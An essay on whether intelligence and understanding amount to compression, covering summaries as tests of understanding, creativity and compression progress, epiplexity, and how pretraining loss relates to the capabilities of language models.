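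Practical wisdom raises the opposite problem, because it seems to be understanding that nobody can compress into principles. Aristotle thought that a wise person judges particular cases well without applying explicit rules. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a mental model can be tacit, like a chess grandmaster's sense of a position. They also argue that the wise person can't store every detail of every past predicament, and that her success in new situations is evidence of compression. This last inference doesn't follow, because she might instead compare each new case with thousands of remembered ones, which would take much less compression. Their more convincing reply is that people are under pressure to put what they understand into principles but don't always manage it, and that they manage it better in physics than in ethics. If so, a grandmaster could understand chess deeply and still summarise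 it badly.

### Why a summary works as a test for people

We ask people for summaries to find out how they will cope with new cases. Queloz and Beckmann think the concept of understanding developed as a convenient stand-in for this kind of robust competence, which is hard to observe directly. We use the concept to decide whom to trust and learn from. On this argument, a good summary is evidence of a good mental model, and a good mental model is evidence of competence in new conditions.

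They also think that these habits have shaped the way people understand things. A mental model has to predict well, but it also has to fit into a person's memory and be easy to use in thought. To win trust, its owner has to display it in a short conversation, and to teach it she has to get it across in a limited time. Everything on this list except prediction favours simple models. Queloz and Beckmann express the trade-off as keeping

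L(D|M) + λL(M)

as small as possible, where λ is the weight given to simplicity. If λ is 1, this is the ordinary description length. A physicist looking for a unifying law might set it higher, and an ethnographer who cares about the particulars of a culture might set it lower.

A system that only has to predict accurately has much less need to keep its model simple. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop opaque understanding, which is high predictive power in a form too complex to display or teach. They put many deep learning systems and large climate models in this category. Historians' simple schemes of political and economic pressures are nearly the reverse, since they make events intelligible but predict only modestly.

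Some evidence suggests that having to explain something exposes gaps in people's understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. People gave themselves lower ratings after writing step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their understanding of facts or film plots, which suggests that asking people to explain how something works is more revealing than asking them to retell something.

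*Selective attention to question-relevant text information precedes high-quality summaries*, an eye-tracking study, gives more direct evidence. Readers who later wrote good summaries spent longer on the relevant paragraphs and looked back more often from these to the introduction, which contained the question. They didn't remember more of the text in general. This fits the idea that a good summary comes from connecting the parts of a text, although the study doesn't test whether these readers would do better on a new problem.

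A summary is also only a small part of what Queloz and Beckmann would look for. They list five indicators of understanding, which the table applies to planetary orbits.

| Indicator | Example | Does a summary exercise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Principled explanation | Using Kepler's laws to explain why Mars moves faster near the Sun | Yes, if it gives principles as well as facts |
| Accurate prediction | Calculating where Venus will be next month | No |
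| Success on hard cases | Working out the path of a comet with a very long, thin orbit | Only if the material is itself unfamiliar and difficult |
| Handling "what if" questions | Saying how long Mars's year would be if it were four times as far from the Sun (eight times as long) | No, unless someone asks a follow-up question |
| Errors that follow a pattern | Going wrong mainly where the planets' pull on one another matters, because Kepler's laws ignore it | Not in a single summary |

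Even the first indicator is optional. *An Automated Summarization Assessment Algorithm for Identifying Summarizing Strategies* lists deletion (cutting examples, trivial details and repetition) among the standard techniques. A student can do this competently and produce an accurate summary that explains nothing.

### Why the test can fail for language models

According to Queloz and Beckmann, the indicators work because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to show them consistently without a mental model, though they don't claim that the indicators are infallible. A student who wanted to fake her way through a degree would have to memorise a good summary of every topic, and most people would find it easier to learn the subject. A language model doesn't face the same choice, because its training text may contain millions of summaries, often next to the works they summarise. It might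 reword an existing summary, or pick out the kinds of sentence that usually matter.

Post-training could make this problem worse. People presumably prefer answers they can follow, so training on their preferences rewards clear text, but nothing forces the model itself to become simpler. A person with a limited memory usually has to simplify her own picture of a subject before she can explain it simply, whereas a network with billions of weights may be able to learn clear summarising as a separate skill.

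The same difficulty affects exams. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake. These questions are a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand in the same ways as people, and Mancoridis and colleagues found models that could define a concept but not apply it. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) compares giving a model a human test to putting a pulse monitor on a robot. Any number it showed wouldn't mean what it would for a person.

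Some evidence suggests that getting the right answer and explaining it are less closely linked in models than in people. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 keynote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a test using puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. When people produced the right grid, they also stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. For OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models, the figure was about 70%. In the remaining cases, the models' rules were either wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea.

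Mitchell recommends the kind of control experiment that exposed Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was reading people's faces. A similar control for summaries would be to have a model summarise a work so new that nobody has summarised it, so the model couldn't reword a summary from its training data. The model would then be asked what would change if one of the work's findings were false, and skill at deleting text would be little help in answering that.

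A bad summary is also weaker evidence against a model than against a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect even the most capable AI systems to fail at some tasks that look obvious to us, so such a failure doesn't by itself show a lack of general ability. They also wouldn't infer broad ability from an excellent score on one type of test.

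AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, can play well but can't explain its play. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its internal representations for chess concepts that people lacked. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they kept only concepts that another AI program could learn and that contained information missing from human games. They turned these concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, who got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples. Four players is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that AlphaZero had knowledge that people could learn, which a summary test would have missed because AlphaZero can't write.

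The most capable language models don't necessarily explain best. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weak models parts of the reasoning that 12 stronger models had written on the way to correct answers, then measured how often the weak models solved the problems. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, although Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was also among the most accurate. These texts were working notes, not summaries for a reader, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the models could summarise.

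Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a small model to explain. They gave it both the problem and its solution, and rewarded it when its explanation made the correct solution more probable to a student model. This reward alone would have encouraged the teacher to repeat the answer, so they also penalised steps that the student found improbable given the question and the explanation so far. Students trained on the teacher's explanations averaged 49.5% on three sets of mathematics and science questions, while similar students trained on edited reasoning from a far larger problem-solving model averaged 46.6%. The lead is modest, but the larger model was much better at solving problems, so a model that explains something badly may understand it well but lack training in explaining.

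## The case that creativity needs more than compression

Kepler had Brahe's tables in front of him, and his laws made them shorter. Someone who invents a new method or concept often has no such data to start from, so it isn't clear what she could be compressing. In 2026 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong made this the basis of an essay, *Compression Presupposes Its Object*, which argues that intelligence isn't fundamentally compression. (The forum's automatic filter rejected the essay because the author had used AI to polish the writing. The author says the ideas are human.)

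### What a solution adds to a problem

The essayist distinguishes two activities that people call compression. Zipping a file makes a shorter version of something that already exists, whereas writing a short program can create something that wasn't there before. In the essayist's view, a 12-line program that prints the first million digits of π doesn't compress anything, because nobody needs to have the digits beforehand.

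Zipping is conservative, meaning that the output contains nothing the input didn't. For a given compression program, the output o depends only on the input i, so o = f(i). Creative work is additive, so its result is o = f(i, g), where g is what the thinker contributes. In the biblical story, two women each tell King Solomon that a baby is hers. Their testimony is symmetrical, so compressing it can't identify the mother. Solomon proposes cutting the baby in two, and the women's reactions show him who the mother is. The essayist's mathematical example is forcing, a method that Paul Cohen invented in 1963 to show that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. The hypothesis doesn't mention forcing, so Cohen had to contribute the method himself.

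The two formulas exaggerate the contrast, because the essayist holds the compression program fixed but lets the thinker vary. If we also hold fixed everything Solomon knew and thought, his proposal depends only on the case before him. A trained compressor also contributes a great deal beyond the data it is given. Chinchilla used 140 gigabytes of weights to compress every file. Solomon, however, needed information that nobody had given him yet and chose an action to get it, whereas a compressor works on whatever data it receives and doesn't choose what to find out next.

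Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is divided in the same way. Solomonoff's predictor supplies the model of the world, and a separate planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward. *Compression Presupposes Its Object* argues against the identity claim by pointing out that the theory compressionists cite already has a part that isn't compression. This is a good argument against the view that all intelligence is compression, because picking the best of many futures doesn't shorten anything. It doesn't count against the narrower view of Chaitin and Wilkenfeld, which is about comprehension.

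### False if strict, empty if loose

Someone who gives up the claim that compression and intelligence are the same thing could still argue that compression is sufficient for intelligence, or at least necessary. The essayist uses a crystal as a counterexample to sufficiency. Its atoms settle into a lattice with a very short description, but a crystal does the same thing whatever its surroundings and can't look for a different regularity when they change.

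The essayist disputes the claim that intelligence requires compression, using the philosopher Ned Block's example of Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up a stored response to every possible situation. Blockhead seems unintelligent, but the essayist doesn't think its lack of compression is the reason. If a short program that gave the same responses replaced the table, the essayist thinks the machine would be no more intelligent, because someone would still have put the answers there and the machine wouldn't have found them.

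This argument is weaker than the one about the crystal, because a short program couldn't store all the responses and would have to work them out. Working out the right response to any situation is close to what most people mean by intelligence. The essayist objects that the program merely carries out a fixed policy, but so does every deterministic program, including one that searches.

Another argument is that knowledge can narrow a search without being compressed. When Edison was looking for a lamp filament, it helped to consider only conductors with high melting points. The essayist points out that a huge, redundant table of materials would have narrowed the search just as well as a short rule. That is true for the materials in the table, but a rule can also cover an alloy that nobody has measured, which may be what an inventor needs.

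As a last resort, a defender of the thesis could count any finite, reusable representation as compression. Intelligent systems do compress in this sense, but so does a logic gate, so the claim would no longer distinguish intelligent systems from other systems. The essayist's dilemma is therefore that the thesis is false if compression is defined strictly, and true of almost everything if it is defined loosely.

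The hardest case for the essayist is the story of the schoolboy Gauss, whose teacher told him to add the numbers from 1 to 100. He noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make fifty pairs of 101, which gives 5,050. The general formula, n(n + 1)/2, is shorter than a list of additions. The essayist accepts this, but says that Gauss's creative act was to replace the problem of adding the numbers with the problem of pairing them, and that the short formula is only a result of that act. The essayist argues that any clever idea looks short afterwards, so calling it compression doesn't explain how anyone found it or chose what to compress.

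The point about explanation is right, but Gauss found the pairs in the numbers rather than adding them, even though the teacher's instruction didn't mention them. In posing the dilemma, the essayist also gives too little attention to comparative claims, such as the claim that one description of some data is shorter than another. These claims can be false, so they aren't empty, and they don't require intelligence and compression to be identical. The essayist dismisses them because listing every possibility solves a problem as well as a short rule does, but that is true only when the list is short enough to go through.

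### Compression progress

The best-known compressionist account of creativity is comparative. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that what makes data interesting is how much better a learner is getting at compressing them, and not how well she compresses them already. He calls the improvement compression progress:

progress = C(old compressor, data) − C(new compressor, data)

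Here C is the total number of bits needed to describe the data, including the compressor's own length. Both compressors have to compress the same data, since otherwise a learner could score well by switching to easier data.

For example, suppose a learner copies out one of the 10,000-bit strings from Grünwald's tutorial bit by bit until she notices a pattern in it.

| Data | Bits before | Bits after | Progress |
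|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0001 repeated, pattern already known | 344 | 344 | 0 |
| 0001 repeated, pattern just noticed | 10,000 | 344 | 9,656 |
| The same with ten bits flipped, pattern just noticed | 10,000 | 484 | 9,516 |

Schmidhuber's measure gives a score of zero to noise, which nobody can compress, and to familiar patterns, which the learner has already compressed. Shannon's measure of surprise gives random coin tosses the highest value. Schmidhuber thinks this is the wrong notion of surprise for explaining curiosity, and that a robot should be equally bored by a dark room and a screen of white noise. His first design, from 1990, rewarded a program for its prediction errors. Such a program can get stuck watching noise, because the errors never stop, so in 1991 he began rewarding improvements in prediction.

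Schmidhuber applies the idea to both science and art. For him, a discovery is an unusually large compression breakthrough, such as Newton's law of gravity, which shortened the description of every falling object anyone had observed. A listener tires of a song she has just heard ten times, but she also dislikes one so strange that she can't find any pattern in it. The best song for her has a regularity she doesn't know yet but can learn quickly. Scientists and artists produce data of this kind themselves, which partly answers the complaint that a creator has nothing to compress. They can run an experiment or sketch a tune and then find the regularity in the result.

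The score depends on the learner, so a student who rediscovers a known proof can make as much progress as the person who first found it. To measure what is new to the world, we would have to compare an idea with the best description anyone already has. The score also depends on the amount of data. If the repeated string were 10 million bits long, noticing the same dull pattern would save almost 10 million bits. Many inventions, such as new drugs, are valuable for what they do rather than for how much they simplify. Schmidhuber deliberately leaves out such external rewards.

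He also partly agrees with the essayist, in that his framework sets the goal of a creative system but doesn't say how to reach it. A separate part of the system has to choose actions that will lead to progress, and the theoretically best way to choose them can't be computed. In the 1991 version, a second network learned to predict how much the first would improve, which let the program look for promising data before it had learned anything from them.

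### Which deductions mathematicians keep

Mathematics is a good place to test these ideas, because almost none of the valid deductions from a set of axioms interest anyone. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that the mathematics people value is the small part that compresses well through layers of definitions and theorems.

Their model is about macros, which are names for longer expressions. Suppose you could write a number only as a row of 1s, so that 365 took 365 symbols. If you add macros for ten and a hundred, you can write it as three hundreds, six tens and five ones, which takes 14 symbols. Any number up to 999 then takes at most 27. Adding a macro for the next power of ten raises this limit by only 9 symbols but lets you write numbers ten times as large, so a few macros give an exponential gain.

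This works because only the number of 1s matters. When order matters, as in a string of letters, there are far more expressions to cover. A two-letter alphabet gives 2^100 strings of length 100, and a short list of macros can't shorten most of them much. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of macros of each length grows only polynomially, then at every scale some strings shrink by no more than a constant factor. Doing better would require exponentially many macros, which is more than anyone could remember.

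Formal proofs are strings in which order matters, so one might expect them to resist compression. To check, Aksenov and colleagues measured Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics for Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The version they used, from October 2025, had 463,661 entries after they merged a few that referred to each other. For each entry they measured three things:

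- **Depth:** how many layers of earlier entries it rests on.
- **Wrapped length:** how many tokens it takes to write, using the names of other entries.
- **Unwrapped length:** how many basic symbols it would take if every name were written out in full.

If each entry mentioned the one below it twice, every entry would be two tokens long, but an entry ten layers up would unwrap into 2^10 (1,024) basic symbols. Mathlib is much like this. The median wrapped length stays at roughly 50 to 120 tokens to a depth of about 300, while the unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest entry when unwrapped, a result in algebraic geometry, would be about 10^104 basic symbols long.

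Most other deductions probably don't compress like this. For example, some long logical formulas can't be satisfied by any assignment of true and false to their variables. Computer scientists believe that proving this for a typical such formula requires checking nearly every assignment, and that no clever definition would shorten the proof. Such theorems are easy to state and as true as any in Mathlib, but hardly anyone is interested in them.

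The evidence from Mathlib is one-sided, however. Its contributors chose what to include and deliberately split long arguments into named pieces. The measurements show that valued mathematics compresses well, but not that people would value anything else that compressed equally well. The contrast with ordered strings also depends on a typical choice of macros. Nested macros such as ab, abab and abababab also double in length with each layer, even though order matters in them.

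Aksenov and colleagues hope that compression can help AI systems judge which mathematics is worth exploring. One of their scores divides an entry's unwrapped length by its wrapped length, so it is high where definitions save a lot of writing. Another divides the length of a proof by the length of the statement it proves, so it is high for short claims that are hard to prove. They show that the second score can be gamed. One example is the claim that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols, where k is an enormous number with a short name. The claim is short, but any proof of it within the system needs at least roughly √k symbols, so it scores extremely high even though few mathematicians would find it interesting.

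As a remedy, they suggest a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which an entry also gains if other high-scoring entries depend on it. They haven't yet compared any of these scores with mathematicians' own judgments. They also take the existing definitions as given, and leave open whether a program could propose good new ones efficiently enough.

### New to anyone with limited time

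Cohen's result already followed from accepted mathematical principles before he proved it, as did every theorem in Mathlib, so in classical information theory the proofs added almost no information. Running a fixed procedure on some data can raise their Kolmogorov complexity by at most about the length of the procedure, and a short program with unlimited time could list every theorem of set theory. The essayist's standard for calling zipping conservative therefore makes Cohen's proof conservative too. If the proof was new in some important sense, that sense must involve the work of finding it.

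One way to measure such work is logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett defines in *Complexity in the Universe* as, roughly, the number of steps a computer needs to produce an object from a nearly minimal description. A string of zeros is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A string of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest description is the string itself, which is quick to print. The second million digits of π may be deep, because the only short program we know for them has to calculate the first million first.

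The description has to be nearly minimal because a program can produce any object quickly if it simply contains that object. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett treats the extra length of such a program as a set of ad hoc assumptions about where the object came from. He also proves that no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one (the "slow growth law"). A proof can therefore be deep even if the axioms are short, and its depth reflects the computation needed to get from the axioms to the proof.

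Aksenov and colleagues conclude that highly compressible mathematics is shallow in Bennett's sense, because expanding a stack of definitions takes little time. That follows only if the stack is close to the shortest description. A program that tries every possible proof in order of length until it proves the right theorem may be much shorter than the stack and vastly slower to run. Bennett's term "cryptic" is more useful here. It describes an object whose nearly minimal description is hard to work out from the object itself. Good definitions seem to fit this case, because they are hard to find even though anyone can expand them afterwards.

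Logical depth measures computational work, but not how much there is to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of that for observers with limited computing power. Among the models that run within a set time, it selects the one with the smallest expected description length, L(M) + L(D|M). The length of this model, L(M), is the data's epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can extract. L(D|M) measures what still looks random to the observer.

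One rough estimate of epiplexity adds up how many fewer bits the finished model would need to encode each piece of training data than the model needed when that piece first appeared in training. This total is very nearly Schmidhuber's compression progress over the whole training run.

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The team trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30, whose output was in effect random to them. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly with more computing power, and this rule had by far the highest epiplexity. The programs for the three rules are almost the same length, so their Kolmogorov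 complexity wouldn't predict this difference.

This helps to explain how a learner can form concepts that aren't stated in the problem. Conway's Game of Life runs on a few simple rules about neighbouring cells, but it produces "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders aren't in the rules, and an observer with unlimited time could ignore them and just run the rules. An observer with less time has to recognise gliders and learn what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues found something similar with rule 54. Models that predicted the final row directly acquired more structure as their computing power grew. Past a certain level of computing power, a model that could work through the steps one at a time did better, and the measured structure dropped abruptly, probably because that model had learned just to run the rule.

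A predictor may need abilities that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues note that a crime novelist can choose the murderer and then plant the clues, whereas a reader has to reason from the clues to the murderer. In one experiment, they generated sequences from a table of probabilities for eight symbols and showed a model only part of the table. The model learned to use that part and to infer the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the data did no inference.

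The measured structure also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that produces imaginary market crises. A model can learn a lot from the output, but the measured structure can fall sharply if the model also receives the simulator's code. Novelty therefore depends on an observer's knowledge as well as her computing power. Novelty still isn't the same as value, because epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its usefulness for a particular purpose.

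Chess provides some evidence that the extra structure can be useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. Working back from the position to the moves is harder, and models trained that way compressed the games less well. But they extracted more structure, and after further training they were much better at judging who was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles.

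### Generating ideas and ranking them

These replies explain why some ideas are worth more than others, but they mostly assume that somebody already has the ideas. Compression progress compares a new description with an old one, so the new one must already exist. Logical depth counts the steps to a proof but gives no way to choose them. So the replies don't answer the essayist's question of how Gauss thought of pairing the numbers.

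A good enough way of ranking ideas would be sufficient for creativity only if we could try every idea, and there are far too many. An alphabet of 30 characters gives about 10^148 strings of length 100. A computer scoring a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10^36 by now. So most of the work has to go into proposing candidates that are already promising.

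Compression can help with this. *Compression Presupposes Its Object* leaves open whether generating ideas involves compression internally, and arithmetic coding bears on that question. Its decoder turns digits back into text. If you give the decoder random digits, it still produces text, and it produces probable texts most often. With the three-letter alphabet used earlier, the digits 110 decode to "CA", whether or not anyone ever wrote that message. Decoding random digits is equivalent to ordinary sampling from a language model. Whatever a model has learned by compressing old text therefore shapes the new text it proposes.

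A model's most probable proposals resemble its training data. If the model gives a new idea a probability of 2^−60, it will take about a billion billion samples, on average, to produce it. Search can need far fewer samples when partial successes are recognisable, because it can keep them and build on them. In AlphaZero, for example, a network suggests promising moves, a search looks ahead to see where they lead, and the results are used to train the network to make better suggestions. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, which are short, and ended up with megabytes of learned structure.

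So compression alone doesn't explain creativity, and search has to be added. But the fingerprint comparison undersells compression, because a short formula or a good definition often helps someone make the next discovery, whereas a fingerprint doesn't help anyone commit the next crime. A change in the language used for descriptions is the hardest part to account for. As the essayist points out, theorems about optimal compression take a programming language or a set of models as given. Changing the language changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for unlimited data but can be decisive for a person with a page of notes. Inventing a concept is a change of this kind, and Aksenov and colleagues leave the same task open when they ask how a program could propose new definitions.

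Long attempts at a problem also involve search, which makes it even harder to separate what pretraining contributed to a language model's results from what came later. If a model proves a new theorem, then to judge how much the model and the search each contributed, we would need to know how the same model performs without the search and how the same search performs with a worse model.

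## Whether models that compress better are more able and grasp causes

We can compare models that have nearly the same pretraining loss but different post-training to separate the effects of the two stages. Leading developers rarely share the figures needed for this. But in November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published how their models' losses had changed over the years, and their chief scientists disagreed about how much the figures mean.

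After pretraining alone, there is a fairly clear link between compression and ability. Among openly available models released up to early 2024, average benchmark scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the number of bits a model needs per character of text. The correlation is about −0.95 for each type of ability (negative because better models need fewer bits), and it holds across models with different sizes, vocabularies and training data. Kaplan doesn't dispute the link, and writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The dispute is about finished models, which have also gone through post-training.

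### Small improvements in loss

Pachocki argues that anyone who wants to understand advances in AI should track how fast developers are getting better at training compressors. To support this, he published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. OpenAI's researchers had relied on this test for some time. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among people who worked on that model, reports that the researchers consider the internal codebase their best held-out text because they know it isn't public, and that they joke that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the single repository that holds the company's code.

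Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that these figures use natural logarithms. Perplexity is therefore e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and we can also calculate the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the actual next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
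| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Models with major mathematical results | from about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

Going from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the compressed code only about 16% shorter, yet GPT-4 was nowhere near producing major new mathematics. Defenders of the identity claim need small savings to accompany large gains in ability, since naming the murderer in Sutskever's detective novel also saves very few bits. But OpenAI changed its post-training a great deal over the same years, so the figures alone can't show that better compression produced the mathematics.

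They also don't explain why particular abilities appear at particular losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the scale. Even if lower loss were the same thing as greater understanding, we might still be unable to predict what a model with a loss of 0.76 could do.

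### Equal loss, unequal ability

In his reply, Kaplan compared loss with scores on a capability index. The research group Epoch AI developed the original index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models can be placed on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete.

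Anthropic uses its own version. According to the notes *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's post, lists these examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
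| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 are the most useful pair to compare. Their losses are the same to three decimal places, presumably because OpenAI built both on the same or very similar pretrained models, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. If Epoch's rule of thumb applies to Anthropic's version, the gap corresponds to about three doublings of the time horizon. In Epoch AI's public index, o1 scores 142.67, almost the same as in Anthropic's version, and o3 scores 147.06, so Anthropic's private benchmarks don't seem to have distorted these two scores much.

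However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so o1 also uses far more computing power than GPT-4o on each question. Some of the 15.5 points come from that extra computation, which no one could have predicted from GPT-4o's loss.

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a better compressor can be the less able model. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o in the table supports Pachocki's view, however. Neither was trained to reason at length, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. This is only one pair, and OpenAI improved its post-training in the roughly nine months between the two models, but the result fits the earlier ones for open models.

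Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differ in ability despite having nearly equal losses; oaoage gives their scores as 130, 133 and 140. (Each company measures loss on its own code, so we can't compare Anthropic's losses with OpenAI's.) But *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that an internal Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower loss and a clearly higher score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Both pretraining and post-training may have improved, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the higher score.

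The history of the whole field is more informative than any one pair. Models became much more able during a period when compression barely improved, at least at one leading developer. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers began to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

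### The fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI's loss has since begun to drop quickly. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 published models, leaving out an unreleased one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then 7.1 times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before that date and about 14% a year afterwards. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

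The steeper line depends on the few models released since the break, and on a single kind of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. One version of this criticism is that developers now train their models on more code, which could make a model much better at predicting code without improving its other predictions as much.

OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The effect could be large compared with the changes in score. If a new vocabulary cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more surprisal on average, and a model that predicts only as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement, and part of the curve would look flatter than it should.

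Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but mentions that OpenAI admits its held-out text is small. A small sample makes each loss less certain, but every model predicts the same text, so much of the error should cancel when we compare models. Training on more code is the more serious worry, because its effect wouldn't cancel.

### How much improvement comes with better compression

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two sources of progress with openly available models, which anyone can run on any text. He took 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that ranged from 8 billion to a trillion weights. For each he measured how well the underlying pretrained model predicted text written after its training data ended, with a correction for differences in tokens. He then fitted the equation

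score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

where the score is the one on the public index. The coefficient c shows how fast scores rise among models whose pretraining is equally good. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so progress at a fixed perplexity was 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

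Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. This is some evidence against the worry about code, but it comes from other companies' models. If OpenAI changed its training data more than those companies did, its curve could still be misleading.

I would not read the other 48% as the share of progress that compression causes. Better-funded developers tend to have both better pretraining and better post-training, so low perplexity is partly a sign of a developer that is good at everything. Release date is an equally rough proxy, since it covers any improvement that perplexity misses, including training on material that resembles the benchmarks. Nineteen models are too few to separate all these factors. Ivanov also warns that the result may not transfer to closed models. Still, the result makes both extreme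 positions hard to defend, because perplexity clearly helps to predict scores, and newer models are clearly more able than older ones with the same perplexity.

The relationship between compression and ability also can't be exact. Ivanov imagines a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable in every other way. Real models have less extreme flaws, but they can lose many bits on details that hardly matter, such as a programmer's choice of variable names, and save very few by correctly predicting the step that makes a program work.

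### Drawing out an ability or creating one

Raschka, much like Pachocki, suggests that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge. If they are right, o1's ability was already present in its pretrained model, and the loss measured something real that GPT-4o's index score did not reflect.

One way to test this is to give the pretrained model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

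1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 256 attempts succeeds about 92% of the time. Reinforcement learning that raised p from 1% to 50% would look like a new ability to anyone who tried only once, even though the model could produce the solution beforehand.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem. With enough attempts, the pretrained models solved more problems, which suggests that reinforcement learning had made good answers more frequent and narrowed the range of answers. But Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on more varied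 tasks, and it solved some tasks that the original model failed on every attempt.

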